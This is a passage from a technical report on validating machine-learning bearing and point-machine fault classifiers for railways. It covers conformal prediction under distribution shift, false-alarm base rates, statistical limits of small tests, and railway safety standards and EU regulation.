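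Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues also tested the models trained on JNU data on CWRU signals, which come from a different machine. The entropy fell, so the models were more confident on these unfamiliar signals. Comparing two logistic regressions, one using the 12 waveform statistics and the other the 11 spectrum statistics, worked better. The two gave the same diagnosis on about 53% of the JNU windows but only 3% of the CWRU windows. On the JNU test, ranking windows by the difference between the two models' probabilities gave an AURC of 0.287, against 0.365 for the waveform model's entropy. The researchers describe this part of their work as newer and less scrutinised.

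### Recognising a new fault or a wrong answer

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested how well confidence distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones on a motor dataset with vibration and sound, using nine methods trained at one speed and tested at another. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the correct answers, pooled training also accepted 88% of the wrong ones. The best method accepted 68%, and most accepted about 80% or more.

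In a second test, two of the motor's six health states were left out of training and counted as new faults. The method that was best at detecting these faults, with an AUROC of 81%, was the worst at detecting its own misdiagnoses, with an AUROC of 60%. A score that detects new faults well may therefore fail to flag misdiagnoses at a new speed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Heterogeneous Neural Blind Deconvolution Ensemble Network for Reliable System-Level Fault Diagnosis* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a fault-diagnosis system with a reliability score, developed on the Beijing bogie datasets, BJTU-RAO. Separate networks extract features for each component from three-axis vibration. The system compares these features with prototypes representing the fault states known from training. If they match, it gives one diagnosis for the whole transmission. If they don't, as might happen with a new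 combination of a bowed rotor and a missing gear tooth, it gives a separate diagnosis for each component, together with a calibrated reliability score. Liao and colleagues report robust results on combinations missing from training.

A list of probable faults with a reliability score is more useful to a depot than a refusal to diagnose. But the test concerns new combinations of faults. A healthy bogie at an untested speed may also match no prototype, so a low similarity doesn't distinguish a new condition from a new fault.

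Comparing several networks is another way to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) tested deep ensembles, groups of separately trained networks, on the CWRU data. One version flagged 94% of the unfamiliar examples as untrustworthy, but also 15% of the familiar ones. Another flagged 98% and 10%. At the 10% rate, a person would have to review six or seven cases a day from the eight-car train in the earlier examples, even if all its operating conditions were familiar.

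### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, apply it to bearings as follows:

1. Set aside N labelled calibration windows and calculate s_i = 1 − (probability of the true class) for each.
2. For a new window, calculate s(y) = 1 − p_y for every possible class y.
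3. Compute p(y) = (1 + number of s_i greater than s(y)) / (N + 1).
4. Keep every class with p(y) above the chosen risk α.

With 19 calibration windows and α = 0.1, a class stays in the prediction set if at least two calibration scores exceed its own score, which is one minus its predicted probability. If the two largest calibration scores are 0.70 and 0.60, every class with a probability above 40% stays. If the model gives a window a 55% probability of an outer-ring fault and a 42% probability of an inner-ring fault, the set includes both.

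The conformal prediction set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α, even if the classifier is poor. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new window's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of calibration scores. An unseen speed breaks this assumption. In the RMS example, the healthy bearing at 1,000 rpm gets a fault probability of almost 100%, so a set calibrated on data from 600 and 800 rpm contains only "faulty".

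The loss of coverage after a shift varies widely. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data with a 90% coverage target, coverage ranged from 84% to 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% after the shift. Small prediction sets don't show that coverage has held. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a kidney-disease model, also with a 90% target, whose coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on data from another source. Two versions of the model still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients.

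Like accuracy, coverage is an average over all cases, so a system that always predicts "healthy" scores well when faults are rare. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the coverage guarantee fails when the mix of classes changes, even if the inputs within each class stay the same. Calibrating each class separately avoids this problem but requires calibration windows for every fault.

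Existing railway applications do not solve the problem of new conditions. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) studies the machines that move track switches and calibrates on half of its test set. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) aims for 99% coverage on circuits that detect trains and assumes that all data come from the same distribution.

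### Repairs and their price

The most direct repair is to recalibrate with labelled data from the new condition. Mei and colleagues trained networks on one laboratory dataset, tested them on another and calibrated on half of the new test data. Coverage stayed at or above the target, although the networks classified only 24% to 36% of windows correctly in a four-class task. At a risk level of 10%, however, the prediction sets held an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four classes, so they were valid but gave almost no information about the fault.

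The alarm rule also undermines the claimed guarantee on false alarms. The proof limits how often a healthy window's prediction set omits "normal", but the rule raises an alarm whenever the set contains any fault, even if "normal" is in it too. With sets this large, most healthy windows would probably trigger an alarm. Sets that contain both "normal" and a fault would be better passed to a person.

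Other corrections suit milder changes, such as known conditions becoming more or less common. Suppose the prediction sets cover 95% of windows at 20 and 40 Hz and 80% at 60 Hz, which averages 90% if the speeds are equally common. If a train spends 80% of its time at 60 Hz, coverage falls to 83%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses this kind of change. A related method weights each calibration window by how much more often similar inputs occur in the new condition than in the calibration data.

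Weighting the calibration data cannot compensate for inputs that are missing from it. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to a class of shifts, but only if the ratio of how often an input occurs in the new conditions to how often it occurred in the old ones stays below a fixed bound. In the earlier example, knock rates above 70 per second occur at a motor speed of 60 Hz but never in the data from 20 and 40 Hz, so the ratio has no bound.

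Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the risk level during use:

α_next = α_now + γ · (α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. Each miss makes later sets larger. According to *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, this restores average coverage after a severe shift, but the sets become much less informative. The method also needs the true diagnosis soon after each prediction, but a depot may not learn it until someone opens the bearing.

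Tests that only detect a shift don't show when a repair is necessary. In the same COVID-19 study, such tests raised an alarm for every task, whether or not coverage had dropped sharply.

### Checking speed and load directly

A range check compares the measured speed and load with those in the training data and rejects any input outside their range, without using the classifier's output. The table applies this rule to tests by Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Neither group ran such a check, so the last column is derived from their training conditions.

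| Test | Training conditions | Accuracy without abstention | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNU bearings, 1,000 rpm | 600 and 800 rpm | 40.64% | Refuses |
| JNU bearings, 800 rpm | 600 and 1,000 rpm | 27.10% | Accepts |
| Motor with unbalanced voltage, 40 N·m | 0 to 30 N·m | 37.1% | Refuses |
| Gearbox, 15 N·m | 0 to 15 N·m | 70–75% | Accepts |
| CWRU bearings, 3 horsepower | 0 to 2 horsepower | 100% | Refuses |

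On the JNU bearings at 1,000 rpm, the check prevents every error, whereas entropy still accepts half of the windows, and 44% of the accepted windows are misdiagnosed. The check also stops the overconfident motor diagnoses at 40 N·m. However, it abstains needlessly on the CWRU bearings.

The accepted cases show that a condition between the tested ones can be as hard as one outside them, and that a network can be weak at the edge of its range. The range check misses such conditions, but a threshold on confidence could have flagged the weaker condition at 15 N·m. The fixed gearbox network had an ECE of only about 5 points there, so its average confidence must have been within about 5 points of its accuracy. Its confidence was higher at 5 N·m, where it was right on 94% to 100% of windows.

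A stricter check accepts only conditions close to a tested one. On the Beijing grid, this could mean motor speeds within 5 Hz of 20, 40 or 60 Hz. A train that accelerates evenly from 0 to 70 Hz would be inside these bands for 43% of the time. For a defect that grows over weeks, the refusals do little harm, because the system can wait until the train reaches an accepted speed. The check also has to consider speed and load together. If the developer recorded 60 Hz only on straight track, separate checks on speed and load would still accept 60 Hz with a lateral load of 10 kN, a combination nobody had tested.

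A range check is only as reliable as its measurements. If a program estimates the speed from the vibration and mistakes 80 Hz for 40 Hz, a window can pass the check even though its true speed is outside the range. An unmeasured load, such as the weight of the passengers, can't trigger a refusal at all.

The check also cannot detect changes unrelated to speed or load, such as a new type of fault, a worn wheel or a faulty sensor. In the motor benchmark with vibration and sound, adding random noise to the signals cut the accuracy of all nine methods to between 17% and 28%, close to guessing among six states. Hamzi and Owhadi found a Paderborn recording in which the vibration data turn to zeros after about three seconds, although its listed speed and load are ordinary. A simple test for missing or constant readings would catch that file. It would not catch a replacement bearing with a different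 number of rollers, which gives a clean signal at a familiar speed, so the system needs the maintenance record to detect that change.

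## What test results can support in a railway safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test result that is good enough for one use of a classifier may be too weak for another, because the harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what people do with it.

### Advice, longer intervals or a stopped train

| Use of the classifier | Effect of a missed fault | Effect of a false alarm |
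|---|---|---|
| Advice to depot staff, with inspections unchanged | Inspections find the fault as late as before | An unnecessary inspection |
| Reason to lengthen inspection intervals | The fault stays on the train for longer | An unnecessary inspection |
| Alarm that stops a train, in place of an existing alarm | Possible derailment | A stopped train and a blocked line |

A classifier used only to advise staff needs the least evidence, because a fault it misses leaves the railway no worse off than before, provided inspections stay as thorough as they were. If staff look less closely at bearings that the classifier labels healthy, its misses can make the railway less safe.

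If trains are inspected less often, the classifier has to detect faults that inspectors used to find. Suppose inspectors can detect a bearing defect for two months before it becomes dangerous, and each inspection finds 90% of such defects. Monthly inspections give inspectors two chances to find each defect, so they miss 1% if the misses are independent. With three months between inspections, only two-thirds of defects are inspected in time, so inspectors find 60% and miss 40%. To keep the total missed at 1%, the classifier has to find 97.5% of the defects that inspectors miss.

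An alarm that stops trains must also have a very low false-alarm rate and give the crew enough time to act. If it runs alongside an existing alarm, the faults it misses are less dangerous, but its false alarms still stop trains.

### A bearing alarm that came too late

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars left the track, hazardous chemicals burned, and about 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) gives the probable cause as a failed roller bearing on the 23rd car.

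Three trackside detectors measured the failing bearing at 21, 57 and 141 °C above air temperature. Only the last reading exceeded the railway's lowest limit for stopping a train over a single hot bearing, which was 94 °C above air temperature. The crew was already braking when the train derailed.

The detectors compared each reading with fixed limits and used no learned model, so the accident is not evidence for or against machine learning. It shows how little time a late alarm leaves. The last two detectors were about 31 km apart. If the temperature rose steadily between them, it passed the limit about 17 km before the last one, and a detector in that stretch could have given the crew more time. If the heating accelerated, there would have been less extra time.

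FRA also identified two possible contributing factors at the desk that handled detector readings: its procedures for using the readings and informing crews, and the number of staff on duty. A more accurate classifier may achieve little if its alarms go to an overloaded desk. The safety case for an alarm therefore has to cover the people who receive it and the number of false alarms they can handle.

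### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose one bearing in 10,000 is faulty, and a classifier has a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A single check of a million bearings gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** (100) | 97 | 3 |
| **Healthy** (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 97 of the 10,096 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 100. In general, the share of real alarms is

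p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · a),

where p is the share of faulty bearings, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate. Perfect recall would raise the share only from 0.96% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Accuracy is again misleading. The classifier in the example is 99.00% accurate, but one that missed every fault at the same false-alarm rate would still be 98.99% accurate.

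A classifier can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. At the earlier figures of €100,000 per missed fault and €300 per unnecessary inspection, one check of the million bearings would avoid losses of €9.7 million and cost €3 million in unnecessary inspections. If the check were repeated daily and no new faults appeared, the total cost of unnecessary inspections would exceed the savings by the fourth day, because false alarms would recur every day but finding a fault saves money only once.

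Requiring two alarms before anyone acts could help. If the two checks' errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01% and recall to 94%, and almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. But a healthy bearing that triggers an alarm because the train is running at an unfamiliar speed will probably trigger another at the same speed. If errors always repeated, the second check would not change the false-alarm rate or recall.

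### Sixty faulty bearings without a miss

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies all 60 faulty bearings in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^60. The largest miss rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

The test therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 5%, at 95% confidence. For larger tests without a miss, dividing 3 by the number of specimens gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact calculation.

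| Faulty specimens, none missed | Miss rate may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the example with longer inspection intervals, the classifier needed a recall of 97.5%. Demonstrating this would take a test on 119 faulty bearings with no misses. In a test on 60 bearings, one miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. The Paderborn bearings that Vieira and colleagues used include 11 with natural damage, so even if a classifier detected all 11 faults, its true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

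Using more windows does not solve this problem, because windows from one specimen tend to be right or wrong together. A standard formula for the number of independent observations that k windows from one specimen are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors on two windows. If the classifier gets all of a bearing's windows right or all of them wrong, ρ is 1, and 5,000 windows count as one. At ρ = 0.5 they count as two, and at ρ = 0.1 as ten.

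The calculation also assumes that the specimens are a random sample of the faults that will occur in service and that the classifier did not train on them. Sixty bearings with notches cut by the same tool are not a random sample of those faults.

### Recall in the worst condition

Average recall, like average error, depends on the mix of conditions in the test, which may differ from the mix on a particular route. For any mix, average recall is at least as high as recall in the worst condition, provided that the test included all the conditions the train will meet.

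The number of specimens tested in each condition determines how well the test can limit the miss rate for that condition. If a laboratory tests ten of the 60 bearings in each of six conditions and finds no misses, the miss rate in any one condition could still be as high as 26%. Testing all 60 bearings in all six conditions with no misses lowers that limit to 4.9%, which takes more rig time but no extra bearings.

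A low test score in one operating condition, like an abstention, does less harm when the defect grows slowly and the train soon returns to easier conditions. A developer can argue this in a safety case by specifying the conditions in which a diagnosis will be relied on. The argument does not hold for a bearing that overheats within an hour.

### How to state the tested range

A claim such as "works under variable speed and load" is too vague to check. The European rail research project FP3-IAM4Rail (2025) uses an operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. Its white paper on AI in railway maintenance sets this out in goal structuring notation, a diagram that links safety claims to the evidence for them. For an axle-box classifier, the description could include:

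- the bearing model, its number of rollers, and the position and type of the sensor
- axle speeds from 3 to 9 turns per second, with acceleration up to 0.4 turns per second squared
- empty to full cars, on straight track and in curves down to a stated radius
- wheel diameters, wheel wear and air temperatures during the tests
- the fault types and the smallest damage tested
- the combinations of these that the tests covered

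For each tested combination, the results should give the numbers of faulty specimens, healthy specimens, misses, false alarms and abstentions. An abstention on a faulty bearing should count as a miss unless another check follows in time. Otherwise, a classifier could reach perfect recall by abstaining on every hard case.

### Railway standards and risk assessment

The European standard EN 50126 covers the safety process for a whole railway system. Engineers identify hazards, estimate the risks, decide how much risk reduction they need and assign safety requirements to each function. These requirements include a safety integrity level (SIL) for each safety-related function, from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. A classifier that replaces a safety alarm probably needs a SIL, but one that only advises staff may not.

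EN 50129 sets out the structure of a safety case for electronic signalling systems. Bearing diagnosis is not signalling, but the structure is a useful model because it includes the conditions under which the safety argument holds. The range of operating conditions in which a classifier was tested would belong in that part of the safety case.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, covers software in signalling systems and on board trains. National standards bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026, so EN 50716 has now replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657. It applies fully to existing systems only after major modifications. A program that analyses recordings on a depot computer appears to be outside its scope.

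EN 50716 rates machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. Developers can still use it if they justify the choice in the software quality plan. At Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, the standard has no recommendation for or against it.

The standard gives four reasons for caution, and all of them apply to fault diagnosis:

- The training data have to cover enough cases to make an unrepresented situation sufficiently unlikely in practice.
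- Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software's behaviour their tests have covered.
- The function is a statistical approximation, so it is difficult to check whether the software learned the right one.
- The software learns correlations and not causes, and small changes in the input can alter the answer.

Unseen operating conditions fall under the first reason, and networks that recognise individual bearings are an example of the third. CENELEC concluded in 2023 that there was still no generally recognised good practice for verifying such software.

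The standard also requires an impact analysis and a record for each software change, with the extent of new testing depending on the integrity level. Retraining a classifier once a year could fit that procedure, but a model that adjusts its weights with every batch of data would be hard to accommodate, since the version the assessors examined would no longer be the one in use.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April 2026, adds guidance on machine learning but no new technical requirements. The consultation closed on 26 June, and the CENELEC project listing gives April 2027 as the publication date. BSI, the British standards body, says the working group also plans to acknowledge machine learning's potential in areas that are not safety-critical. As of December 2026, the 2023 text still applies.

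The common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, also applies to significant changes to the EU railway system. A railway that replaces inspections with a classifier would have to judge whether the change is significant. If it is, the railway can use one of three methods to show that each risk is acceptable, and an independent body assesses the work.

1. *Follow a recognised code of practice.* This is difficult for a learned classifier because no recognised practice exists yet.
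2. *Compare with a similar system already accepted as safe.* The existing inspections could serve as the comparison if the railway can show that the classifier and the remaining inspections together find faults at least as well.
3. *Estimate the risk explicitly.* This needs figures for recall, false alarms and the rate at which faults develop.

For a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the method's design target is one failure in a billion operating hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 5,000 years for a fleet of 100 trains that each run 6,000 hours a year. The target for a classifier that misses bearing faults can be less strict, because a miss leads to an accident only if a bearing is also failing. Even so, testing alone is unlikely to justify using a classifier as the only protection against a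 derailment.

A simpler safeguard can reduce how much the safety case depends on the classifier. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Keeping fixed-limit temperature detectors alongside a vibration classifier resembles the second arrangement. The detectors would still stop the train if the classifier missed the fault, although their alarm may come late, as it did at East Palestine.

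### Whether diagnosis is a safety component under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a safety component of a product under EU safety law is generally high-risk if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

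Under this definition, a classifier that stops trains is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent accidents. One that helps a depot plan its work, with all inspections unchanged, probably is not. One used to justify longer inspection intervals probably is, because a missed fault would leave a damaged bearing in service. The supplier determines the intended purpose, but describing the product as an efficiency tool would not be enough to exclude it from the definition if a failure would endanger passengers.

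Even so, few of the Act's requirements apply directly to trains. EU law on rail interoperability is listed in Section B of the Act's first annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems under Section B, according to the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One of these articles, reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, requires EU lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account in future rail acts on AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

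According to the law firm Cooley, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For trains, the date depends on when the rail acts change. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic but not in rail traffic, so it does not cover rail software that runs outside the train.

### Point machines in service

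One of the more informative field studies is about track equipment. In *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, researchers at the train manufacturer Alstom trained networks to recognise faults in point machines from the power they use while moving the track switch. The labelled data came from test benches, with one machine of each of two types. The researchers then applied the classifier for the MJ type to unlabelled data from metro and rapid rail lines in regular service.

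| Data | Machines | Duration | Movements | Alarms | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ, test bench | 1 | 9 days | 1,110 | – | – |
| MJ, metro | 28 | 121 days | 58,407 | 178 | 178 |
| EbiSwitch, rapid rail | 17 | 60 days | 13,119 | 21 | 21 |

The bench test is weak evidence because the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the movements in each class to training and the rest to testing, so both sets came from the same machine. The field data are much stronger evidence about false alarms because they come from other machines, including EbiSwitch, a type absent from the classifier's training data. None of its 199 alarms was false.

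The field data still don't support the claimed precision, that more than 99.99% of alarms are real. All 178 alarms were correct, but even if they were independent, up to 1.7% of alarms could be false at 95% confidence. They may not be independent, because one faulty machine can trigger an alarm at every movement, and the paper does not give the number of machines behind the 178 alarms.

Recall in service is unknown because the experts confirmed alarms but did not search the other movements for missed faults. The researchers acknowledge this for EbiSwitch. For MJ, the type the classifier was trained on, they report a miss rate of 0.12% from the test bench. The MJ bench data also contain no misaligned parts, although the paper lists misalignment as one of the four main causes of failure.

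Checking a random sample of the unflagged movements would leave the number of missed faults very uncertain. If experts examined 300 of the 58,229 unflagged MJ movements and found no fault, up to 1% of the unflagged movements, or about 580, could still be faulty. Since the classifier found 178, its recall could be below 25%. It would be more efficient to check whether the classifier had raised an alarm before known machine failures, and to examine the unflagged movements that came closest to triggering one.

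### An instrumented train on the regular network

For *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment*, Posner, Dazer and colleagues (2026) equipped a German high-speed test train with accelerometers, strain gauges and pressure sensors. They wanted to detect collisions and objects under the train, not bearing faults, but the trial shows how to collect varied data in service. On 22 days, the train ran on the regular network at up to 198 km/h, through tunnels, on less well maintained secondary lines and in different weather. Wheel-speed sensors, satellite positioning and temperature sensors recorded the conditions, and a camera helped identify events that nobody had noted during the run. A bearing trial with such records would have most of the condition labels it needs.

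The researchers expected no unusual events in regular service, so they staged 197 of them on a private test track over eight days. They drove the train over objects such as roof tiles, steel pipes and a shopping cart, and used a freight wagon where safety rules prohibited using the train. For selected objects, they repeated the test with both vehicles at the same speed to separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the object.

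If normal data come from the regular network and bearing-fault data from a test track, a classifier may learn to recognise the track rather than the fault. Including fault-free runs on the test track would expose this. Repeating some tests on two vehicles would show whether a diagnosis learned on one works on the other.

### Silent running beside existing inspections

In silent running, a classifier analyses data from trains in service and stores its diagnoses, but nobody acts on them. Existing inspections and alarms continue, so the classifier adds no risk if it misses a fault. The trial includes real faults at their natural frequency and the speeds, loads, weather and wear of normal service.

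The design of the trial determines what it can show:

1. Freeze the classifier and its alarm threshold before the trial, and start a new count after any change.
2. Store each diagnosis with its time, speed, available load data and any abstention.
3. Have inspectors examine bearings without knowing the classifier's output. If they look only at bearings with alarms, the trial will have the same gap as the point-machine study.
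4. Also examine bearings that leave service for other reasons, such as scheduled overhauls, to find damage that both the inspectors and the classifier missed.
5. For each confirmed fault, record when the classifier first raised an alarm and when the existing system did.

The last record provides the comparison with an accepted system that the common safety method allows. Gao, Ruan and colleagues compared detection times in a similar way in their railway-line tests, but a safety case would also need the number of false alarms.

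Silent running gives results on false alarms much sooner than on recall. A fleet of 100 eight-car trains has 6,400 axle-box bearings. If no healthy bearing triggers a false alarm during the trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that would do so in a trial of that length is about 0.05%. Recall, however, is measured on damaged bearings, and a depot that finds 12 a year needs five years to collect 60. Operators with the same bearing and sensor could pool their results, and rig tests could supply more damaged bearings if the safety case reports these separately from natural faults.

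The trial also has to include the difficult conditions. A trial from April to September contains no frozen track, and a trial on one line may contain no long descents. Silent running cannot test how staff respond to alarms, because nobody sees them. A period of advisory use, with all inspections still in place, can test this before the railway lengthens any inspection interval.
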